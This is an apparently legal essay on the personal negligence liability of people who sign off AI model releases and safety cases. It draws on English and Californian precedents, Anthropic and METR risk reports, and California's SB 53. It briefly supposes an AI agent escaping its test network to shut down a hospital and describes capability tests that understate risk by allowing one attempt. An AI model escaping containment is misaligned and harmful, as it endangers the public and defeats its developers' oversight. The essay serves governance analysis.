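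In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords had to assume that Ducat's carelessness had sunk the ship, but four of the five judges still held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn, for the majority, thought a duty would be unfair because international rules already divided the risk of lost cargo between its owners and the shipowners, and both sides had insured on that basis. A claim against the society would have added another layer of insurance. The cargo owners had no dealings with the society, a non-profit body working for safety at sea.

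Lord Lloyd, the dissenter, reasoned that Ducat had absolute control in practice. Ducat had no legal right to detain the ship, but nobody would have sailed it against his recommendation. Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that Ducat owed a duty to the crew, and the society's own barrister was inclined to agree. A Greek judge later found the technical director of another classification society guilty of negligence over the *Iron Antonis*, which sank in 1994 with all 24 crew, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

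In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector and an association both owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in the crash of a home-built aircraft. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports, one man bought and assembled the kit, the inspector approved the work and certified the aircraft as airworthy, and the association issued the certificate to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox. Lord Justice Hobhouse refused to apply *The Nicholas H* to personal injury, and thought it would be remarkable if an injured passenger had no claim against the person who had carelessly passed the aircraft. In 2018 the Supreme Court supported his general approach in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire*, holding that judges should not reconsider whether a duty is fair when established principles already cover the case.

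| Case | Loss | Reliance | Who was at risk | Defendant's control | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Merrett v Babb* | Financial | Buyers relied on the valuer without knowing his name | Two buyers named in his instructions | Strong influence on the decision to buy | Yes |
| *Williams v Natural Life* | Financial | Franchisees relied on the company | Prospective franchisees | Ran the company | No |
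| *The Nicholas H* | Physical damage to cargo | Cargo owners relied on the shipowner | Owners of cargo on one ship | Could in practice stop the voyage | No |
| *Perrett v Collins* | Personal injury | Passenger did not need to have read the certificate | People in or beneath one aircraft | Aircraft could not lawfully fly without approval | Yes |

The passenger probably succeeded where the cargo owners failed because the cargo owners were businesses with insurance and a contract that already dealt with the risk. Control cannot explain the difference, since Ducat could have kept the ship in port. Someone killed by a toxin made with a model's help has no contract with anyone that deals with that risk.

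But a physical injury is not always enough. In 1992 British geologists tested wells in Bangladesh, though not for arsenic, and published a report. A villager poisoned by his drinking water sued the research council responsible for the geologists. The House of Lords rejected his claim in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006) because the geologists neither controlled nor were responsible for the country's water supply. By contrast, the British Boxing Board of Control controlled the medical arrangements at every professional fight in Britain, and in 2000 the Court of Appeal held that it owed a duty to Michael Watson, a boxer who suffered brain damage after waiting too long for resuscitation. A researcher who publishes an evaluation of somebody else's model resembles the geologists, but an approver whose consent is required to launch a model is much closer to the aircraft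 inspector.

### American inspectors and directors

The nearest American rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. They are liable for physical harm that their carelessness causes to a third party if the carelessness increased the danger, they had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the victim, or the harm resulted from reliance on their work.

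Claimants have used the rule against organisations that certify products. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware allowed a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher to proceed with his claim against the laboratory that had tested and listed it. In *FNS Mortgage v Pacific General Group* (1994), a California appeal court held that a trade body, when listing a type of plastic pipe as approved, owed a duty of reasonable care to the owner of a housing development where the pipe failed.

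Such a claim can fail because of the purpose of the work. In *Artiglio v Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical owed no duty to women with breast implants because its general research on silicone was too remote from the later use of silicone in the implants. If Google DeepMind wrote its published safety case purely as research, as the outside reviewers thought possible, the people who approved it could make a similar argument.

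These cases concern organisations, so a claimant suing an employee would have to combine them with the rule that employees answer for their own torts. California's Supreme Court dealt directly with individual decision-makers in *Frances T. v Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman installed outside lights at her condominium after a burglary, and the board of the owners' association ordered her to disconnect the circuit. An intruder attacked her that night in the dark. The court held that she could sue the directors personally. A director is liable for taking part in a negligent decision, or for carelessly failing to deal with a danger under the board's control that they knew or should have known about. The claimant must also show that a prudent person with the director's knowledge would have acted differently.

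An executive or committee member who approves a dangerous model could fall within that rule. The same court has given individuals more protection when the only harm is financial. In 1970 it refused to hold the president of an insurance agency personally liable for money a client lost because of the president's careless management.

### The victim of a model's cyberattack

For example, a safety case might claim that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself, cannot get out of the developer's test network, and the approver might not notice that nobody tested one of the connections. The agent gets out through that connection and shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because the doctors cannot see her allergy list. The hospital pays to rebuild its systems, and a pharmacy next door loses a week's sales.

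The patient's family has the best claim. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar escape, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that gets out of its test environment. They consider it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law. Their analysis is about companies, but much of it also applies to the approver, who would struggle to call an escape unforeseeable when the safety case was written to rule one out.

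A large number of possible victims makes a court's decision harder. An aircraft inspector puts at risk the people in one aircraft and those beneath it, but a model connected to the internet could harm people anywhere. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from a training camp on an island while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe a duty to the yacht's owners, but Lord Diplock would have limited that duty to people with property near the place of escape, a limit that is hard to apply to such a model. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that judges sometimes cut off liability that looks enormous or indeterminate, and a judge may be even more reluctant to impose it on an individual living on a salary. But one patient's death is neither an unusual kind of harm nor hard to measure, and it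 would be odd if her family's claim became weaker because the approver had endangered more people.

If a criminal had used the model to attack the hospital, the approver could also blame the criminal. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts now generally let a third party's misuse defeat a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and developers' own warnings about misuse make it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, so the outcome may differ between states.

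Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sees a stronger defence where someone else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently as a result. He is much less persuaded by the argument that the model was an independent actor. A California statute in force since January 2026 removes most of the doubt on that point, because it bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

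The approver's power also matters. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations, would point to the geologists in *Sutradhar*. The claimant would answer that a recommendation can amount to control if leaders nearly always follow it, as Lord Lloyd thought Ducat's recommendation did.

The pharmacy would probably recover nothing. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost trade when a huge leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles suburb, because their losses were purely financial. The hospital's loss is harder to classify. If the attack ruined equipment, that is property damage, but if the machines still work and only data was lost, the developer and the approver would call the loss financial. Choi notes that data breach cases have become an exception to the usual American bar on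 claims for purely financial loss.

### The customer who relied on a risk report

Suppose a bank reads a developer's published risk report, buys access to the model and loses money when the model behaves in a way the report had ruled out. The bank's negligence claim against the person who approved the report is weak in both countries.

In England, *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) is the main obstacle. Investors who bought shares in reliance on a company's audited accounts could not sue the auditors, because the auditors had prepared the accounts so that shareholders could supervise the company, and anyone might have used them to decide whether to invest. A risk report on a public website has just as open a readership, whereas Babb knew which two people would rely on him and what they were about to buy. Under *Williams*, the bank would also have to show that the approver had personally taken responsibility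 to it. It would have little evidence of this in a report written throughout as what "we" believe, even if it could find out who held the approver's job.

California's leading case, *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992), also involved auditors. The state's Supreme Court held that investors in a failed computer company could not sue its auditors for ordinary negligence, because only the client could. It allowed a narrower claim, for negligent misrepresentation, by people whom the auditor had intended to influence in a particular transaction. A bank might be able to bring this claim if the approver signs an assurance specifically to get that bank to complete a particular purchase.

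Choi also raises the possibility that courts will come to treat AI developers' staff as professionals, like doctors and lawyers. The bar on claims for purely financial loss would then not block a malpractice claim. This would probably help the bank less than it appears, because professionals generally owe their professional duty to their clients, and the approver's client, if any, is the employer.

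The result can change if a false assurance leads to an injury. In *Randi W. v Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for a former colleague that left out complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a pupil there accused him of assault. California's Supreme Court held that she could sue the districts whose officials had written the references, although she had never seen them. It was enough that the references had misled the people who hired him. If a hospital installs a model because an approver wrote that it was safe for setting drug doses, a patient who receives a fatal dose is in a similar position to that pupil.

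An approver is less likely to be personally liable for refusing a release than for approving one. *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998) concerned an English safety inspector who negligently imposed excessive requirements on the operators of a bungee jump. The Court of Appeal held that he owed the operators no duty, because his duty was to the public. Unlike the inspector, an AI approver does not act under a statute, but customers who lose money because a model never launches would find it at least as hard to show that the approver owed them a duty.

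### When several people signed

If a council of five approves a model unanimously when three votes were enough, each member can point out that the model would have launched, and done the same harm, without their vote. If every member could escape liability that way, a larger majority would protect them better than a narrow one.

The UK Supreme Court rejected that kind of reasoning in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a dispute about insurance for businesses closed by the pandemic. The judges imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen could have done it. They said it made sense to call each person's push a cause, even though none was necessary. A court would have to extend this reasoning from insurance to negligence. California's courts already ask whether each person's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test designed partly for cases where each cause would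 have been enough on its own.

Even if a court treats every vote as a cause, not every voter is necessarily negligent. In the invented council from the previous section, where two members each knew half of the problem, a court would judge each member on what they knew and what they should have asked. A member who voted against release did not cause it, provided the minutes record the vote. The person who wrote the safety case may be the only one at fault if they concealed the gap from careful approvers.

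### When management would have gone ahead anyway

The approver's best argument on causation may be that refusing to sign would have changed nothing. Ducat could hardly have argued this, because the trial judge in *The Nicholas H* thought the owners were highly unlikely to sail against his advice. An adviser whose chief executive often overrules the safety staff could argue it more convincingly.

An English medical case limits the argument. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), a family doctor failed to send a baby with a serious infection to hospital promptly. The hospital treated the baby badly when she arrived two days later, and the trial judge found that it would have done so even if she had come earlier. A majority of the Court of Appeal still held the doctor liable. Lord Neuberger reasoned that a doctor whose delay deprives a patient of the chance of proper treatment cannot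 avoid liability by showing that the hospital would have been negligent too.

On that reasoning, an approver who missed an obvious flaw could not argue in defence that a reckless chief executive would probably have ignored a warning about it. That defence would still work if the chief executive could reasonably have accepted the risk, for example because a second filter covered most of it. The claimant would then need evidence that a warning would have stopped the launch, and a precedent such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would help.

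English courts sometimes compensate a lost chance when the loss is purely financial. If there was a 40% chance that executives would have acted on a warning, a customer who had proved that the employee owed them a duty of care might receive damages for 40% of the loss. The courts have refused such damages to patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery, so an injured claimant would probably need to show that the warning would more likely than not have worked.

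California claimants can also fail because the attacker might have succeeded anyway. In *Saelzer v Advanced Group 400* (2001), assailants attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex with broken gates and no daytime guards. Her claim failed because nobody identified the assailants, so she could not show that they were intruders whom a working gate would have kept out. A victim of AI-assisted hacking may not know which model the attacker used, or whether a rival's model would have worked as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

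### Lawsuits that name individuals

Claimants have begun to sue individuals at AI developers over decisions to release models. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They alleged that Altman had overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test the GPT-4o model before its launch in May 2024. They also sued ten unidentified employees who, they alleged, had taken part in or authorised decisions to bypass the company's safety testing. California lets claimants sue unnamed "Doe" defendants and add the names later, so a family can file a claim before it knows who signed. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the teenager had misused the product.

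In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, brought a similar claim against OpenAI, Altman and unnamed employees. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her and that Altman had overridden safety objections to release the model. Adams took no part in her son's conversations with the model, so her position is closer than Adam Raine's to that of a cyberattack victim. Both complaints accuse Altman of rejecting warnings rather than making an honest mistake, which makes the safety staff who asked for more time potential witnesses for the claimants.

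## When an honest approval is negligent

Once a court has found that a signer owed the victim a duty of care, it must decide whether the signer was careful enough. A signer can be negligent despite acting honestly. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, the court rejected a farmer's defence that he had honestly used his best judgement about a hayrick that caught fire. But an approval that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily negligent. In 1947, two patients at an English hospital became paralysed after an anaesthetist gave them spinal injections for minor operations. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody in the profession knew of this risk at the time. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident with "1954 spectacles".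 A hospital that continued the practice after a textbook described the danger in 1951 could not have relied on the same defence.

A signer whose safety case fails because of a flaw that nobody in the field knew about could rely on *Roe*. But somebody will have known about most flaws or could have found them, and the court will then need a standard for how much the signer should have done.

### Reasonable care

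Under the ordinary standard, a court asks what a reasonable person in the signer's position would have done. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant who didn't take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident it would have prevented (P) times the size of the loss (L).

Suppose rerunning a doubtful test would cost $20,000 and prevent a disaster costing $5 billion. The cost of the test (B) divided by the loss (L) is 0.000004, so skipping the test is careless if the chance of the disaster is more than four in a million. If the only effective precaution is to delay the launch at a cost of $100 million, launching on time is careless only if the chance is more than 2%. When the possible harm is this large, a signer will struggle to justify skipping any cheap check, and the serious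 arguments will be about expensive ones. English courts weigh the same factors without using a formula.

Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied them, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

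### Customary care

American courts apply special rules to doctors and lawyers. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that a jury in a malpractice case may decide only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession, not whether those customs were reasonable. The claimant normally needs an expert witness to prove what the custom is. A practice followed by a recognised minority can count as customary even if most of the profession dislikes it. Courts in many states will not hear the claim until a member of the profession has certified that it has merit. Professionals cannot use a contract to escape liability for malpractice.

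Choi rejects the common idea that this standard is higher than reasonable care. A profession may demand more of its members than a jury would, or less. The standard is meant to stop juries from blaming a doctor whenever a patient dies, since some patients die despite good care.

The choice of standard could decide a case against an AI developer. *AI Misfeasance or AI Malpractice?* (Crootof 2024), a review of Choi's article, uses OpenAI as an example. In March 2023 the company published an account of the harms ChatGPT's underlying model might cause and of its attempts to reduce them. A jury applying reasonable care could treat that document as evidence that the harms were foreseeable, and find that OpenAI had done too little to reduce them or had released the model too widely. Under customary care, OpenAI could reply that it had done more than most of its competitors.

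American courts differ in how far they defer to custom, as two cases about blood banks show. In early 1983 doctors suspected that blood transfusions could spread AIDS, but no test for the virus existed. Some experts wanted blood banks to use a hepatitis test as a rough substitute. A baby in California and a woman in Colorado caught the virus from transfusions that year, and both cases reached appeal courts in 1992. In *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, the California court held that the blood bank was not negligent in failing to use the substitute test, because blood banks were not using it at the time. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana*, Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the claimant to argue that the whole industry's screening was unreasonably poor.

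A signer in California would cite *Osborn*, which concerned an uncertain danger, an imperfect test and an industry that had not yet agreed what to do. But the court treated blood banking as a professional service, so the signer would first have to persuade a judge that approving AI models is one too.

### Bolam and Bolitho

English law applies a similar standard. In 1954 John Bolam, who had depression, received electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. The doctor gave him no relaxant drug, staff barely restrained him, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Doctors disagreed about whether drugs or restraint made the treatment safer. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors do not. The jury found for the hospital.

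The judge framed the test for any work that requires "special skill or competence". An English court could therefore apply it to someone who approves AI safety cases, and would not first have to decide whether that person belongs to a profession.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) set a limit. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had two attacks of breathing difficulty in hospital. Nurses called a senior doctor each time, but no doctor came, and he then suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The hospital accepted that a doctor should have come. The senior doctor testified that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway. Only a tube would have saved him, and experts disagreed about whether it would have been acceptable not to use one.

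The House of Lords found for the hospital. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a judge need not accept expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely.

Solicitors in Hong Kong used to pay the seller's solicitor the full price of a property in return for a promise to send the documents later. One seller's solicitor took the money and disappeared. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), the Privy Council in London held that the lender's solicitors had been negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid, even though nearly all solicitors in Hong Kong followed the same practice.

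*Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000) is closer to AI testing. Hospital screeners reported three women's cervical smears as negative, and the women later developed cancer. The experts agreed that a screener should pass a slide only with "absolute confidence" that it was normal. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because the slides contained abnormalities that ruled out such confidence, even though defence experts thought a competent screener could have passed them. If developers came to accept Buhl and colleagues' rule that they must presume a system unsafe, a signer who approved a model despite doubts about its safety would be in much the same position as the screeners.

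### Whether AI work is a profession

In the United States, a judge must decide whether the customary care standard applies to an occupation. Choi proposes three tests: whether the work depends on judgement because the science is uncertain, whether serious harm is sometimes unavoidable even when practitioners are competent, and whether society needs the service despite that harm. He argues against looking for degrees, licences and codes of ethics, since courts were already applying malpractice law to doctors when medical education was still chaotic.

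Choi finds that AI work only partly qualifies on judgement. Much of it is routine or follows established mathematics. Developers choose a learning method and its initial settings largely by trial and error, but training then proceeds without them. They can also measure the result more systematically than ordinary programmers can, by checking how well the model handles data held back from training. But he concludes that AI testing is "not yet a mature science". The standard measures rely on past data, models often do worse in real use, and hostile users can provoke strange behaviour.

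Choi writes about the people who build models. Someone who approves a safety case probably has a stronger claim than they do to be exercising professional judgement, because no held-back data contains the right answer to how dangerous a model is.

AI work passes the test of unavoidable harm more easily. A model only approximates the world, so Choi expects even competent developers to make some harmful mistakes. This argument fits ordinary errors better than catastrophes. A surgeon who operates every week will lose patients, and people would stop becoming surgeons if every death led to damages. If even competent developers would inevitably cause mass deaths occasionally, that would be a better reason to withhold the models than to protect the people who approved them from liability.

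In Choi's view, AI currently fails the test of social necessity. He compares it with flying in the 1930s, when the *Restatement of Torts* classed aviation as "ultrahazardous" because aircraft were hard to control, did serious damage when they crashed, and were not yet a common or essential form of transport. Operators had to pay for damage on the ground even if they had been careful. Choi recommends this kind of strict liability for AI in the near term. Later, he would have courts apply a standard of customary care where experts still disagree, and reasonable care where they have settled on basic standards.

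Strict liability would let a victim recover from the company without proving that anyone was careless, so the signer would matter much less to the victim. But it is still a proposal, and Choi's reason for it is weakening. He wrote in 2024 that AI models were only beginning to come into common use, and they are far more common now. A claimant could still argue that a general need for AI does not show that society needed this particular model this month. Refusing to sign delays one product, whereas a shortage of surgeons leaves people without operations.

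Crootof agrees with Choi about strict liability but finds his tests vague, since they don't specify how "substantial" the uncertainty must be or when a service becomes "essential". Vagueness is a bigger problem here than in questions left to juries, because a judge chooses the standard of care and that choice becomes a precedent that later courts may find hard to change. She also doubts that one standard must cover all of a professional's conduct. A jury can see, without deferring to custom, that a pharmacist who accidentally puts the wrong pills in a bottle has made an ordinary mistake. On that approach, a court might defer to accepted practice on how to interpret an ambiguous test result, but apply a reasonable care standard to a signer who approved the wrong version of the document.

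### The case for licensing

Choi treats the immaturity of AI as a reason for caution about giving its practitioners professional status. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, argues instead that a field with no agreed standards needs a profession to create them. She would require engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. They would need standard training and proof of competence, they would have to follow technical and ethical rules, and a tribunal of their peers could end their careers.

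Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in as little as four weeks. Later reviews found basic errors in how they had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some of them. Sharma argues that a licensed engineer would have hesitated before selling them.

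Her strongest argument for sign-off is that a licence would help employees refuse to approve unsafe releases. An executive can reject an unlicensed engineer's opinion that a release is unsafe. But if approving it would be malpractice, a licensed engineer has a personal obligation to refuse, which the employer cannot waive and which any licensed replacement would share.

But a licence for engineers might not cover the people who give the final approval, such as a chief executive who has not built anything for years. The law would have to require a licence to approve a safety case as well as to do the engineering. Otherwise, if a company's engineers refused to sign, an unlicensed executive could sign instead.

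The methods for writing safety cases are so immature that it is also hard to say what a licensing exam would test. If a professional body adopted today's methods as its rules, a signer who followed them would have a good defence under customary care, even if the methods were poor. Choi raises another problem that applies to both his plan and Sharma's. Several of the field's leading figures have said publicly that the industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself, and a self-governing profession would consist largely of the same people. Sharma accepts that professions can restrict competition and offers ways to limit this, but thinks the risk is worth taking because AI affects so many people who cannot judge its quality.

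### When practice is not settled

A customary care standard works best when practitioners share a custom, and the few developers with published frameworks do not yet have one. A claimant might not find an expert who can say what competent signers do, because most people with relevant experience work for a defendant, a competitor, or an evaluator that depends on developers' cooperation. Choi sees an advantage in such a small community, because its members may agree on good practice sooner, but the same few companies could also agree on a low standard.

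The standard of reasonable care can apply without an industry custom, though the jury then has little to compare the signer with. English judges faced this problem after a television mast more than 1,200 feet high collapsed at Emley Moor in Yorkshire in 1969. The design was new, and its engineers argued that they had been working at the limits of existing knowledge. In *Independent Broadcasting Authority v EMI Electronics* (1980), the House of Lords held that they had been negligent because they had not properly considered the combined effects of ice and wind on the mast. Lord Edmund-Davies said that "the law requires even pioneers to be prudent", and that some projects are so dangerous and so hard to make safe that the only proper course is to abandon them.

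This is probably the most useful English authority on a novel safety case. The engineers had to work through the dangers they could identify, even though there were no established methods for doing so. A signer could meet that standard by recording which dangers the company had considered, why it thought the evidence was enough, and what would have led it to hold the model back.

### One approval in four versions

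Suppose a safety case argues that a new model is too weak to help anyone make a toxin. The main evidence is a test of 100 laboratory problems. The model solved 10, well below the company's limit of 40, but it had only one attempt at each. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may fail some problems every time. But an attacker who keeps asking, and can recognise a good answer, will have a much more capable assistant than the test suggested.

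The signer approves the model, and the company releases it without special safeguards. A user makes the toxin and kills several people. In the first version below, all developers test with a single attempt. In the others, some use one attempt and some use many.

| What the signer did | Under reasonable care | Under customary care |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Followed common practice | Possibly negligent, because extra attempts were cheap | Probably not negligent, unless the practice was illogical |
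| (b) Ignored a colleague's warning about single attempts | Probably negligent | Probably negligent if competent signers look into such warnings |
| (c) Did not read the evidence | Negligent, but not liable if a careful reader would also have approved | The same |
| (d) Knew of the flaw | Depends on whether there was good reason to think it minor | Depends on whether competent signers would have accepted it |

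In version (a), a claimant in an American court that applied reasonable care would rely on *The T.J. Hooper*. Under customary care in California, *Osborn* would probably protect the signer. An English claimant would rely on *Bolitho* and argue that it was illogical to allow the model one attempt when an attacker can have thousands. The signer would need a better answer than that this was common practice. The signer might say that the company had set its limit low to allow for repeated attempts, but a limit of 40 would not have been low enough.

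The colleague's warning in version (b) does not prove that the tests were bad. *Bolam* protects a practitioner who chooses one respectable opinion over another, so a signer who examined the warning and rejected it for stated reasons could be wrong without being negligent. Ignoring the warning is different, because the signer has not chosen between two opinions, and doing so may even be reckless.

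Version (c) looks easiest for the claimant, but the claim could still fail under *Bolitho*. The doctor in that case was at fault for not coming, but the claim failed because she could properly have done nothing if she had come. A signer who never opened the file could likewise argue that a responsible body of developers accepted single attempts, so reading the file would not have changed the approval. That argument would fail if the file contained something no careful reader could have accepted, such as a note that the model had solved 60 problems when an engineer let it try again.

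A senior signer can also leave some of the reading to others. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a tube into the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby, then asked a more senior doctor to check it. The Court of Appeal held that only the senior doctor, who missed the mistake, had been negligent. A chief executive might therefore avoid negligence by asking a competent person to check the tests, but that person has to look at them.

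Version (d) covers two kinds of approver. The first knows that the testers allowed a single attempt, considers this, and honestly but wrongly concludes that the model would still be too weak with more attempts. A court would examine the reasons for that conclusion. The second knows that the tests are worthless and approves anyway, which is dishonest and may lead to a claim for fraud.

### Judging in hindsight

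A court judges the signer on what they knew or should have known when they signed, but it does so after people have died. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this timing matters. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates half-hour recordings, with slides, in which actors argued about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost $1 million. Kamin and Rachlinski followed Hand's formula and instructed participants to favour the operator only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

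One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. Only 6 of these 25 participants (24%) would have hired one. The others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and the river had flooded a bakery. Of these 51 participants, 29 (57%) held the city liable for negligence, although three-quarters of the first group would have made the same decision as the city.

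About half of the trial participants also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the warning may have failed because participants did not have to act on it. In earlier experiments that did reduce the bias, participants had to write down reasons the outcome could have been different.

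The experiment has limits. The participants were students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion or any instruction on the burden of proof. A trial may also make people want to blame someone, which a planning hearing does not. And the first group may have been the one in error, since people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet. AI signers may make the same error, because they approve models before anyone has seen the kind of catastrophe the safety case is about.

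Judges, like jurors, are prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which judges who knew that harm had occurred were more likely than those who did not to think it foreseeable and to find negligence. This matters in England, where judges decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes a related error, outcome bias, which leads people to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless.

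Customary care offers some protection against hindsight bias, because it directs attention to what other signers were doing at the time rather than to how likely the disaster was. The protection is incomplete because the expert witnesses also know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found the bias in surgeons reviewing operations and doctors reviewing diagnoses. A signer's best evidence may be a risk estimate written before the release, with the reasons for it.

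### Two episodes at Anthropic

Two disclosures by or about Anthropic show how these standards might apply to real decisions. Neither involved a known injury, so neither could support a negligence claim.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several departures from it. Some tests had lacked "basic elicitation techniques", ways of getting a model to show its full ability. The company's two examples were best-of-N, in which the model tries several times and testers keep its best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in steps. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, which it said had given its teams time to improve their methods. Anthropic believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

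The invented tests above have the same kind of gap, but Anthropic had recorded it in the internal report on the models' capabilities. Anyone who approved the models based on that report could have asked how much the missing techniques would have changed the scores, and would be in the same position as the honest signer in version (d). Under reasonable care, a court would look for the basis of the company's belief that the risk was low, and might consider how easily the testers could have added the techniques. Under customary care, the word "basic" would help a claimant because it suggests that competent testers already used the techniques. It would not prove that they did, since a company can call a technique basic in October even if few testers were using it consistently in the spring.

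The other episode concerns Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which had to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In April the company had clarified that its threshold referred to a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

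METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

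Under customary care, the person who approved the August estimate would have a strong defense, because experts disagreed. Most of METR's team thought that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR acknowledged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered the acceleration obvious, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as interpreting the evidence to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold. But he also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The August estimate of just under two times falls well inside this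 range of opinion.

Judging whether an approver took reasonable care would require checking what information was available at the time. METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and included data on newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. Nobody approving the August report could have relied on those results, because they did not yet exist. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A juror who had read that might find it hard to imagine the earlier uncertainty. The 1.97 figure is different because METR derived it from numbers already in the private report.

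Sam McCandlish, who according to Brinsa was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer again by November, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. A signer who had recorded that much doubt in August would have good evidence of careful judgement, but would find it harder to explain why the public version sounded more certain than the private one.

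## Laws on false or mistaken statements about AI risk

Negligence law compensates people for harm, so a company usually owes nothing for a careless sign-off that injures nobody. But several statutes make developers pay penalties or damages for false or mistaken statements about the dangers of their models, even if no model has hurt anyone. Most apply to the company, not the employee who approved the statement. The main exception is the American law on selling shares to the public, under which the people who sign a company's filing can owe investors money for an honest mistake.

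### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also not misstate how it follows its published safety framework.

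A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The ban would therefore not cover a false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

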